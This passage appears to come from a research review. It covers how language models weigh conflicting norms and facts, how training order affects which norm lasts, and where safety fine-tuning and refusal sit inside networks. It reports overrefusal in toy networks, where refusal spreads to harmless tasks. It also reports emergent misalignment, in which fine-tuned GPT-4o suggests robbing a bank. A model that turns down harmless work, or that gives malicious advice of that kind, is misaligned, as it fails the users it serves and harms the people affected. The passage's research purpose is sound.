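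A second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave nearly the same result at 86 million parameters: 59.4 percent against random errors and 50.1 percent against the false rule. With this corpus, the preference for correct solutions over random errors was already present at 12 million parameters. Krestnikov also trained models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors, with no upward trend, and within a percentage point of 50 against a false rule. At least in this range, larger models were no better at rejecting a consistent false rule.

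The difference was larger in the models' own solutions than in these shares. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of the test problems correctly after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with the false rule. Part of this gap could arise even if the models had no preference for the truth, because random errors divide the remaining probability among many wrong answers.

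### When one side is more common

Models' preference for a consistent false rule rises steeply once most solutions in the corpus follow it. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the rule, models with 3.5 million parameters rated the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent did, the figure was 90 percent. These results don't show that the models exaggerate the majority, because a model that exactly reproduced the corpus frequencies would rate the false solution higher in every pair.

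Random errors are much less effective, even in large numbers. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models with one, two or four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from copying | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first result is lower than 59.0 percent because this test included some problems that the main test left out. When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model still gave the correct solution more than a third of the probability. The correct solution's advantage over copying appears to grow with the number of errors, but it grows much less among solutions of equal length, where it is 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. Because each condition had two seeds, Krestnikov concludes only that the preference did not shrink.

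### Why compression does not explain the results

The experiments started from the hypothesis that training favours whatever shortens the description of the corpus. The main results fit this hypothesis, since random errors take more information to store than a consistent false rule. The hypothesis also implies that a model should assign less probability to a false system as that system's description gets longer, but this prediction failed twice.

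One test used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With *N* equally likely rules, recording which one applied takes log₂ *N* extra bits per problem, so the correct solutions should gain share. Instead, the summed share of correct solutions fell to 38.7 percent with ten rules. Part of the decline comes from adding up more wrong answers, but there was no sign of the predicted increase.

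The other test used a single false rule for multiplication and varied the number of constants the model had to learn:

false product = a × b + T[|a| mod L]

Here T is a fixed list of L numbers, and the remainder of |a| divided by L determines which one the rule adds. With L = 1, the rule adds the same number to every product, while with L = 64 the model has to learn 64 numbers. In the largest models, the share of the correct solution was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent for lists of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, so it did not rise with the length of the list.

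Comparing with only the wrong solution in the corpus leaves out the other wrong answers that a model might give when it hasn't learned the list. This comparison would have seemed to confirm the theory, since the share measured this way rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent.

The result for L = 1 is puzzling because adding the same number to every product is a consistent rule, yet the correct solution was ahead at every model size, with 62.6 percent in the smallest. It may matter that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

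Another experiment offers weak evidence that a false rule is at a disadvantage when it clashes with other material. When Krestnikov added checks linking one type of problem to another, the 86-million-parameter models rated the correct solution higher in 60.5 percent of pairs, compared with 51.4 percent without them. Nobody has measured the summed share for this experiment, so the increase could be an artefact.

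### Errors that the model can predict

Whether a model can predict an error seems to matter more than how many constants the rule contains. To test this, Krestnikov again used a list of numbers to add to the product, but varied how the corpus chose from the list. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice. If the entry for 7 was 3, for example, 12 × 7 would become 87. Harder versions used the last digits of two or three numbers. In all versions, the summed share covered the same set of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

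| What determines the wrong answer | Share of correct solution |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

No model learned the rule that used all the numbers, and it had about the same effect as random errors. A pattern apparently matters only if the model can find it. So if a town made Bobs bakers according to some condition that the model could not detect, these bakers should affect it much like random violations. The comparison is not perfect, because the rule that used all the numbers could produce a wider range of wrong answers than the other three.

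When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the wrong one that the false rule produced, the correct one held 65.1 percent, so the 43.4 percent does not show that the models came to prefer the false rule. That figure fell below 50 percent because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers. They may have been less certain about the arithmetic, which the saved results can't rule out. The corpora also contained different problems. The difference between predictable and unpredictable errors persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, so it is probably real, but its cause remains unclear.

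### Norms that depend on the speaker

These problems were not attributed to named people who tended to get them right or wrong. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on a corpus that identifies its speakers uses *personas*, or kinds of speakers, to predict what someone will say on a new subject.

The corpus consisted of equations, each labelled with the speaker who supposedly wrote it. Each invented operation symbol had two meanings, one of which the researchers randomly chose to call true. If a symbol's true meaning was addition, a truthful speaker would usually combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while an untruthful one might use subtraction and get 1. Truthful speakers used the true meaning 80 to 100 percent of the time, and untruthful ones 0 to 20 percent. The model was a four-layer transformer trained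 from scratch.

The main test used seven speakers and four operations. Speakers A, B and C used all four in training. D, E, F and G used only three, so the model had to work out how they would use the fourth. G was truthful on the three operations it used, D was untruthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. The researchers compared two versions of the corpus:

- With a shared pattern, A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing.
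- Without one, A, B and C were each truthful about two of the four operations, with little overlap.

With the shared pattern, the model predicted true answers for G on the fourth operation and false ones for D, fairly consistently over ten repetitions. Without the pattern, there was no clear trend, and the model even tended to predict false answers for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to G's similarity to one of the first three speakers, who was wrong about the fourth operation. The model therefore needed evidence from other speakers that those who are truthful about some operations are truthful about the rest, in addition to seeing a speaker tell the truth three times.

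The experiment shows less about truth than its terms suggest, because the researchers assigned the true meanings at random and nothing in the equations made one meaning better than the other. The model learned that some speakers follow one set of conventions and some follow another. This makes the experiment quite a good model of norms, because "truthful" could just as well mean "follows the customs of Mira's town".

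The synthetic corpus also makes the task easier than ordinary text would, because each equation names its speaker and members of a group agree about nearly everything. In ordinary text, speakers are often anonymous, and honest people disagree with each other.

### Rare speakers

A model may have only a few examples from a speaker. In statistics, *partial pooling* is a way to combine such sparse evidence with evidence from similar cases:

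estimate = w × (this speaker's rate) + (1 − w) × (rate among similar speakers), where w = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of examples from the speaker, and *k* is smaller when speakers differ more from one another. Suppose *k* is 5 and writers similar to Tomas make 10 percent of their Bobs bakers. If Tomas has written about five Bobs and made all of them bakers, *w* is one half, and the estimated probability that his next Bob is a baker is 55 percent. After 45 Bobs, all of them bakers, it is 91 percent.

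In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) tested whether GPT-2 does something similar. Every sentence in an artificial language ended in A or B, with odds that depended on the two preceding words. The earlier of these was one of 110 new words with very unequal frequencies. After one pass through the text, the model treated all sentences with the same second-to-last word alike. With more training, it learned to distinguish the earlier words, but its predictions for rare ones stayed closer to the group average. It matched the true probabilities best after 11 passes. With further training, its predictions moved closer to the observed frequencies, even where those differed from the true probabilities by chance.

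If speakers work like these contexts, a model will at first attribute the surrounding group's norms to an unusual speaker. More training helps it learn that speaker's own norms, but it may still treat a dissenter who appears only a few times as more conventional than the text warrants.

### How models recognize reliable sources

Later work tested whether models could do without the speaker labels. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false, with no sign of who had made them. A false statement replaced the correct fact with a random one. If the first statement is false, the second will be too, so a model can lower its loss by recognizing the falsehood. When a proportion ρ of the pairs is true and there are many possible facts, the average saving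 on the second statement is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether a pair is true is 0.69 nats when half of the pairs are true, but only 0.056 when 99 percent are. With 99 percent true pairs, the model memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its activations did not clearly separate true from false statements until after about 7,500. It then became less confident in the correct fact when the preceding statement was false.

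This directly supports the idea that a model can use one violation early in a document to predict more later. Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. It assigned the correct answer to a factual prompt about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certain-false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict, but these labels usually mark events that an article presents as not having happened. An article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings could therefore have two such labels and no false claims.

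Models can also learn to rely more on some sources than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about them. The training text included statements of who each alias stood for. Statements that began with one random tag always matched the answers, and those that began with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions. It later relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag, although nothing in this second stage showed that they were correct. The effect was small, and on one test a new tag did better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

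*Formality is Favored* by Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) is the most relevant of these experiments to conflicting norms. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on contradictory biographies of invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model favoured the facts in the newspaper-style version 63.9 percent of the time. With only two versions, a model that simply matched their frequencies in the training data would favour each 50 percent of the time.

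To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers that published conflicting biographies of the same people. For some people, they added biographies that supported one group's account or the other's, and varied the proportions. For the rest, the corpus contained only one biography from each group. When the additional biographies were evenly divided, the model had almost no preference about the remaining people. The more often they supported one group, the more the model favoured that group's accounts of the remaining people too. Additional biographies that supported the novels nine times out of ten reversed the original preference for newspaper style.

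The model had learned to favour sources that agreed with the majority on other subjects. This is a sensible way to judge facts if most of the text is accurate. If the model judged norms the same way, it would favour conventional speakers, whether or not their conventions were good.

### Where the network resolves a conflict

Joshi and colleagues also examined how their model chose between the true and false meanings of an operation. Just before the model answered, they could read the true answer from its activations with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 percent, compared with less than 50 percent for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model had evidently computed both answers, whichever speaker it was imitating, and then selected one.

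Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the point at which larger models select between conflicting facts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that differed in only one fact, either the university or the company. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on this text, and comparison models on a version without the contradictions. They then translated each layer's activations into a next-word prediction to follow how the answer developed.

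In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions from the model with contradictory training and from the comparison model became more certain at about the same rate until layer 40. After that, the comparison model's predictions settled on one answer, while the other model's became less certain again. The other three models behaved similarly. This suggests that the competing facts come into conflict near the end of the network, though they may be present earlier, because this way of reading activations is less reliable in early layers.

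Interventions support the idea that late components affect which answer a model chooses. The attention mechanism in each layer has several parallel parts, called *attention heads*. Pham and colleagues strengthened the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer a model had not chosen, and the model switched to that answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. For contradictions about real people and events, the rate was 48 to 78 percent. The original training text probably mentions real subjects in many uncontrolled ways, which makes the competing facts harder to separate.

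The researchers found no set of attention heads that resolved conflicts in general. They suggest that different parts of the network retrieve the competing facts, and the stronger signal determines the output. Their search was fairly coarse, and they ran each experiment only once. If norms work the same way, a model that always follows one rule may still be able to follow the other, and changing the prompt could make it do so.

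### Minority norms and consistent bad ones

These experiments concern true and false statements, arbitrary facts or meaningless symbols. Applying their results to right and wrong conduct is an inference, and it might fail because many norms can be broken in only one way. A multiplication problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so independent mistakes usually differ. In contrast, someone who finds a wallet either returns it or keeps it. People who keep wallets may have nothing else in common, but in the training text they all appear to follow a single rival rule.

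When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model assigned 36 percent of the probability to the correct solution, partly because the wrong ones had no pattern. But if 20 percent of the characters in a corpus follow a norm of returning wallets and 80 percent keep them, the majority's behavior is consistent. The results for consistent false rules are therefore more relevant, and they suggest that a model will usually predict that the next character keeps the wallet.

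A model is more likely to learn a minority norm if the people who follow it are recognizable. Suppose that the characters who return wallets also keep their promises and admit their mistakes. A model could then learn honesty as the habit of a certain kind of person and extend it to situations where the text never shows such a person, as happened with the fourth operation. It would still predict dishonesty for everyone else.

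The training objective does not obviously prevent a model from learning a consistent bad norm. If half of the landlords in a corpus reject tenants from a certain district and nothing distinguishes these landlords from the others, the mathematical results give no reason to expect a model to favour the fair ones. If a newspaper agrees with the rest of the corpus about dates and places, a model might also give more weight to its norms about tenants, although none of these experiments tested whether a source's factual reliability has this effect. But text about unfair landlords may also describe angry tenants and lawsuits, and the experiment with linked checks weakly suggests that such connections could make a model less likely to learn a bad rule.

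The persona hypothesis has become a theory of how AI assistants get their character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, in which a model learns many personas in pretraining and later training selects and refines an assistant from among them. If that is right, a developer could write the desired persona into the pretraining text.

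In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They left the ordinary text in place, including harmful material, and added short comments to about 10 percent of the documents. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, following a list of values, and a special marker identified the speaker. When these comments appeared throughout pretraining, the finished models followed the listed values more closely and chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered.

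The benefit depended on the final stage of training. In that stage, Minder and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant expressed the same values as the marked speaker. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ordinary ones from existing datasets, the improvement shrank. The models had learned the speaker's values from pretraining, but they needed further training to apply them consistently as assistants.

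## How the order of training affects which norm lasts

If early training leaves lasting priors, a model may retain a norm better when it learns it first. Suppose half of the Bobs in a corpus are builders and half are bakers, and most of the builders come early. A model that only copied its most recent text would end up favouring bakers, but one with a lasting prior might return more readily to calling Bobs builders when fine-tuning rewards that.

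Bruijns and colleagues looked for such effects in their copying experiment and then in their language of profiles.

### Learning one task before the other

In the copying experiment, only 22 of 100 networks succeeded with an even mixture of the two tasks, copying the first or the last symbol of a string, while all 100 did when one task was more common at first. In this changing mixture, copying the last symbol made up 90 percent of the sequences for the first 10 passes through the data. Its share then fell steadily to 50 percent by pass 90 and stayed there for 30 more passes. (An appendix gives 30 networks per condition, which doesn't match the main text.)

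Networks in the second group learned one task and then the other, while the successful networks in the first group learned both at about the same time. Which task came first made no difference. Even when every pass used fresh sequences, none of 20 networks succeeded with the even mixture, compared with 19 of 20 with the changing one, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why the even mixture failed so often.

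However, the mixture does not have to change during training. When Bruijns and colleagues kept it at 85 to 15 throughout, in favour of either task, all five networks in each condition succeeded, though more slowly. In the main experiment, copying the last symbol made up two thirds of all sequences over the whole of training, so the two groups differed in overall proportions as well as in order. The benefit seems to come from making one task common enough for the network to learn it first.

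### When refusal spreads to the wrong task

The researchers then fine-tuned only the networks that had learned both tasks. They trained these networks to refuse one task by replacing its answers with a special refusal symbol. Nine tenths of the fine-tuning sequences came from this task, and the rest came from the task the networks were supposed to keep doing.

Both groups learned to refuse the intended task. But early in fine-tuning, the networks from the even mixture also refused the other task much of the time, whichever task it was, while the networks from the changing mixture rarely did. Accuracy on the other task later recovered. These mistaken refusals resemble *overrefusal* in AI assistants, which sometimes turn down harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

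To find out why the groups differed, Bruijns and colleagues examined the second of the networks' two layers before fine-tuning. They removed that layer's attention by replacing its output with an average. They also separately patched the attention *keys*, which help determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the input to the *feed-forward block*, which processes each position on its own.

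| Test on the second layer | Changing mixture: copy first | Changing mixture: copy last | Even mixture: copy first | Even mixture: copy last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attention | 2% | 99% | 52% | 43% |
| Recovery from patching the keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Recovery from patching the feed-forward input | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

After training on the even mixture, both tasks depended on attention in the second layer. After training on the changing mixture, copying the first symbol depended mainly on attention and copying the last mainly on the feed-forward block, although the recovery figures varied widely between networks. Further patching after fine-tuning showed that refusal depended on the same components that had solved the tasks. If both tasks depend on the same components, a change that produces refusal on one will easily affect the other.

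This explanation fits the two-layer networks well. Across many training settings, networks with more specialized components overrefused less (correlation −0.70). In four-layer networks the correlation was only −0.21, so something else must account for most of the variation there. The researchers could have tested cause and effect more directly by artificially separating the two routes in a network trained on the even mixture, but they did not.

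### Early rule-following and late violations

The profile experiment comes closer to norms. It has five rules, from highest to lowest priority: people with a pet crane are doctors, pop listeners live in Chicago, people named Alice are builders, people with a pet rat listen to rock, and tennis players live in Sydney. Someone named Alice who has a pet crane therefore has to be a doctor, and a tennis player who listens to pop has to live in Chicago.

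Bruijns and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers for 800 epochs of 1,200 sentences each. In one condition, 40 percent of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the other, the share of violations rose from 5 to 80 percent. Both groups of models then had 200 epochs of fine-tuning without violations.

The researchers say that both groups saw the same number of violations. A steady rise from 5 to 80 percent would average 42.5 percent, slightly above the 40 percent needed for the totals to match, but their schedule holds the share at 5 percent before raising it. If it stays there for about 53 epochs, the average is 40 percent. The remaining sentences were always split equally between those that followed a rule and those to which no rule applied, so these totals match too. Unlike the main copying experiment, this one separates the effect of order from that of overall proportions.

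Just before fine-tuning, one group was training on 80 percent violations and the other on 40 percent. After fine-tuning, the first group gave less probability to forbidden answers on the targeted prompts than the second, even though it should have had more trouble learning to follow the rules if recent text mattered most.

Three further schedules show which part of the order matters. These are the results for the four that began and ended at either 5 or 80 percent:

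| Violations at the start | Violations at the end | Average | Probability of forbidden answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | low |
| 5% | 80% | 40% | low |
| 80% | 5% | 40% | high |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | high |

The starting share of violations predicted the outcome, and the final share made little difference. Models with a rising share did about as well as models that had seen only an eighth as many violations, while models with a falling share did as badly as those that had seen twice as many. At the end of pretraining, the models with the falling share had followed the rules better than those with the rising share, so a test at that point would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

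The main result does not depend on these five rules. In an appendix, the researchers gave each feature 15 possible values instead of four and drew between 5 and 40 rules at random for each run. Fine-tuning worked better after the rising schedule in every version. They increased the number of sentences along with the number of rules, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The original result might have depended on memorization, because each of the 400 rule-breaking sentences in that corpus appeared about 960 times on average. The larger corpora make this less likely.

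The first layer may explain this result. In models trained on the rising schedule, this layer had a stronger connection between the last word of a prompt and the word that triggers the rule. Blocking that connection increased violations more in these models, and caused hardly any extra grammatical errors. Under both schedules, the first layer's attention weights settled earlier in training than those of the other layers. Rule-following text may therefore have its greatest effect before these weights settle. A researcher could test this by freezing the first layer at different points in training.

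### Clean writing that hides a difference

None of this showed in what the models wrote freely. After fine-tuning, models from all five schedules produced almost no violations, with negligible differences between them. A developer who read only this free output would have had no reason to prefer one schedule to another.

A more likely explanation is the model's familiarity with the fine-tuning sentences. Fine-tuning repeated the same 800 sentences for 200 epochs, and the model can stay close to them when it writes freely, but the targeted prompts required it to apply the rule to an unfamiliar combination of features. The rarity of the situations in question is an unlikely explanation, since half of the fine-tuning sentences triggered a rule. Counting how many of the freely written sentences were copies would help settle the question.

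### Maze agents with two successive goals

In the profile experiment, violations could be wrong in several ways, so the model had no rival norm to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to pursue one goal and then another. The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which the training program rewards successful actions instead of scoring predictions of text. They saw pictures of mazes and had no language, so any lesson for language models is an analogy.

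Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing an object such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Each stage of training lasted three million steps and had a single goal. The goals combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession. They had 298 agents in total, including others that trained with a distracting object in the maze, and each was trained only once.

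They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been a goal. Each agent's choices came surprisingly close to a single ranking of the objects. Leaving out near-ties, scores like those used to rank chess players, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted its preference in about 90 percent of the rest.

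Goals from the first stage of training persisted. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it had also learned to pursue crosses. But when the two goals shared a feature, that feature interfered with learning the new goal. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses could reach its new goal just by continuing to look for red things. It came to value red even more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses.

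Reversing the two stages therefore had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature. Shape also generally guided the agents more than colour did, which is a known tendency of the image-processing network they used.

### Predicting goals from a few hidden variables

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten hidden variables instead of its 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change them. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a weight, and the value of an object is the sum of its two weights:

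value = weight of colour + weight of shape

P(agent goes to the object) = e^value / (1 + e^value)

The second formula applies when the object is alone in the maze, so the only alternative is to reach nothing. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target *T*. Both of the goal's features share equally in the increase:

increase in each weight = (T − current value of the goal) / 2

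Suppose that *T* is 1 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 is missing, so red and cross gain 0.25 each. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
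| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This small model reproduces all three findings. Old weights persist because nothing lowers them, a new feature gains less weight when there is a shared feature, and order matters only if there is a shared feature. Psychologists who study animal learning call the second effect *blocking*. A dog that has learned to expect food after a light will learn little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

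The full method also allows some features to gain weight faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the choices of all the agents together. Given only the sequence of training goals and any distractors, the fitted method correctly predicted, for 87.7 percent of pairs with a clear preference, which object an agent would reach more often. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than chance.

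Brown and Young also tried simpler versions of the method. On their measure of error, where lower is better, the full method scored 0.151 and random guessing scored 0.368. A version that left out the first stage scored 0.204, but one that used both goals and not their order scored 0.153. An agent's history evidently matters a lot, but the order of that history matters much less. One reason may be that only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature.

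### What the two studies leave open

Both studies found that later training builds on what a network learned first rather than simply replacing it, though their evidence has different weaknesses.

In the mazes without distractors, the first goal never appeared during the second stage, so nothing in training pushed the agents to unlearn their preference for blue diamonds. The profile models faced a harder test, because the later text contradicted the rules they had learned. The maze agents also started from random parameters and had to learn to navigate during the first stage. Their early goals may have lasted because they learned them together with everything else. Starting with agents that could already navigate towards varied objects would remove this difference.

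The profile experiment controls the amount of rule-breaking text much better, but fine-tuning always rewarded the norm that was common at the start of the rising schedule. The experiment therefore shows that early practice makes a norm easier to restore, but not that a model will favour the first of two equally consistent norms. To test that, a researcher could train one model on builders and then bakers and another on bakers and then builders, with the same totals, and fine-tune both on text that doesn't mention Bob. If both models then favoured the norm they had learned first, it would show that early training has a lasting effect even when fine-tuning doesn't reinforce it.

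### Order in larger language models

Larger networks might be less sensitive to order. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers on random labels and then on correct ones. Small networks never fully recovered, while the largest became almost as accurate as networks trained on correct labels from the start. But in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, starting with code, mathematics, German or Finnish led to worse predictions of English at every size than starting with English did. The larger language models also trained on more data, so they may have had no more spare capacity than the smaller ones. However, the models that started with English also trained on more English overall, which may explain part of the gap.

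In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the total amount of special data fixed. They moved some of the texts about music from a later training stage into the pretraining of a model with 135 million parameters. This made the model worse at predicting such texts at first, but it forgot less when they then trained it on chemistry. As with the profiles, testing before the last stage would have made the model that later forgot more look better.

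A trace of the training order can last a long time. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six datasets in sequence, then for 30 epochs on all six mixed together. After the mixing, the model's activations still distinguished synthetic material in the first dataset from that in the last with about 63 percent accuracy, down from over 90 percent before. This doesn't show that the trace affects behaviour. For ordinary abilities, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that some studies found gains from ordering the data, while others found little or no effect at scale.

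Evidence about safety training is also mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models with positive text about AI in their pretraining data were still better aligned after identical later training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that starting the interventions 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining often worked best, but a later start also meant less safety data in total.

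The clearest evidence in favour of late training comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens of either web text or text about harmful requests and why unsafe answers to them are wrong. After identical fine-tuning, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often. Training both to prefer more helpful answers then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 percentage points in the version trained on safety text and by 32.2 points in the other.

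Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving two more copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. The copy that had the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on three sets of harmful requests. The copy that had it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, much like models without any safety text. But models with late safety text also refused more harmless requests.

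This result may be compatible with the profile result, because "first" means something different in each. The profile models trained on their early text when their parameters were still random, whereas this experiment varied the order only after 49 billion tokens of other training. The advantage of late safety text also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion. Safety text at the very beginning of pretraining might also have a lasting effect, but the experiment could not detect one because all the copies had the same beginning.

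## What fine-tuning changes and how far the change spreads

Fine-tuning can turn a model that answers every request into one that refuses dangerous ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial language to study what changes inside the model.

### Safe and unsafe requests from a grammar

Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of its action and its object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. In the artificial language, a probabilistic context-free grammar generates a string of *text tokens* that represents the object, and the *task tokens* in front of it represent the action. Each task token stands for a fixed substitution that replaces every symbol with another. If one task token turns *a* into *c* and the next turns *c* into *b*, the correct response to the text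 "a a" is "b b".

Jain and colleagues defined safety arbitrarily, by dividing the grammar's placeholders at one level into two groups. Text from the first group is safe with most task tokens, while text from the second is unsafe with most of them. Some task tokens are unsafe only with text from the second group, so the network has to use both the task token and the text to identify an unsafe request.

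The researchers first taught a small transformer the language and trained it to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned it to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" token, which stands for replies such as "I can't help with that", and to carry out safe requests as before. They compared three common methods of safety fine-tuning and looked at how each one changed the network's *weights*, the parameters by which a layer multiplies its input. If W is a layer's weights before safety fine-tuning, ΔW the change and x the input, the layer afterwards computes

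(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The change was small. ΔWx, its effect on the layer's output, was close to zero for safe requests. For unsafe ones it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that the old weights could hardly produce. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. A single direction accounted for nearly 62 percent of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12 percent within the safe one.

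Jain and colleagues also multiplied ΔW by different amounts before adding it. Larger multiples moved the clusters further apart, which is good evidence that ΔW causes the separation. They found similar clusters when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of two public language models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate safety training as well as the artificial language does.

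### What later work confirmed and revised

Jain and colleagues focused on the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers, where the clusters were clearest. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested the location more directly. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which one model had safety training and the other did not. They copied parts of the safety-trained model into the other, then tested the altered model on harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused.

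In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward weights made the other model refuse 19, 17 and 27 requests from three collections, out of 30 from each. Copying the attention weights produced only 5, 2 and 10 refusals. The second pair showed the same pattern, which supports the emphasis on feed-forward blocks. But the most effective group of four layers was always layers 8 to 11, out of 28 or 32. The clusters that Jain and colleagues saw near the end of the network may therefore result from changes in much earlier layers.

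Refusal also couldn't be neatly assigned to separate parts of the model. In five of six searches, copying more layers from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusals. In the first pair, copying the feed-forward weights transferred 11 of 30 mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Refusal had similarly spread to the wrong task in the copying experiment when both tasks used the same components.

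The single null token may have made refusal look simpler than it is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links refusals that all begin with the same words to changes concentrated in a few directions, and finds that more varied openings spread refusal over more directions. A dominant direction is therefore much less surprising when only one refusal is possible. Researchers still disagree about larger models. Zong and colleagues cite one group that traces refusal to a single direction and another that finds several.

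### When one bad habit spreads

In the artificial language, safety fine-tuning barely affected the requests it wasn't aimed at, but other fine-tuning has much wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

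Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, as reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

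Insecure code and bad car advice differ in subject, format and what the user wants from the model. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid to find out which of these differences matter. The rows are *domains* (what a prompt is about), the columns are *tasks* (what the model has to do with it), and each combination is a *cell*. One version of the grid is in an artificial language and another is in English.

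### A grid in an artificial language

The basic unit of the artificial language is a *step*, which never appears directly in the network's input. Each step has its own small grammar, which turns it into two to five tokens and can produce a different wording each time. A domain consists of 16 steps and a map of which step can follow which. To write a prompt, a program starts with a label for the task, then follows the map for three to six steps and writes out each one.

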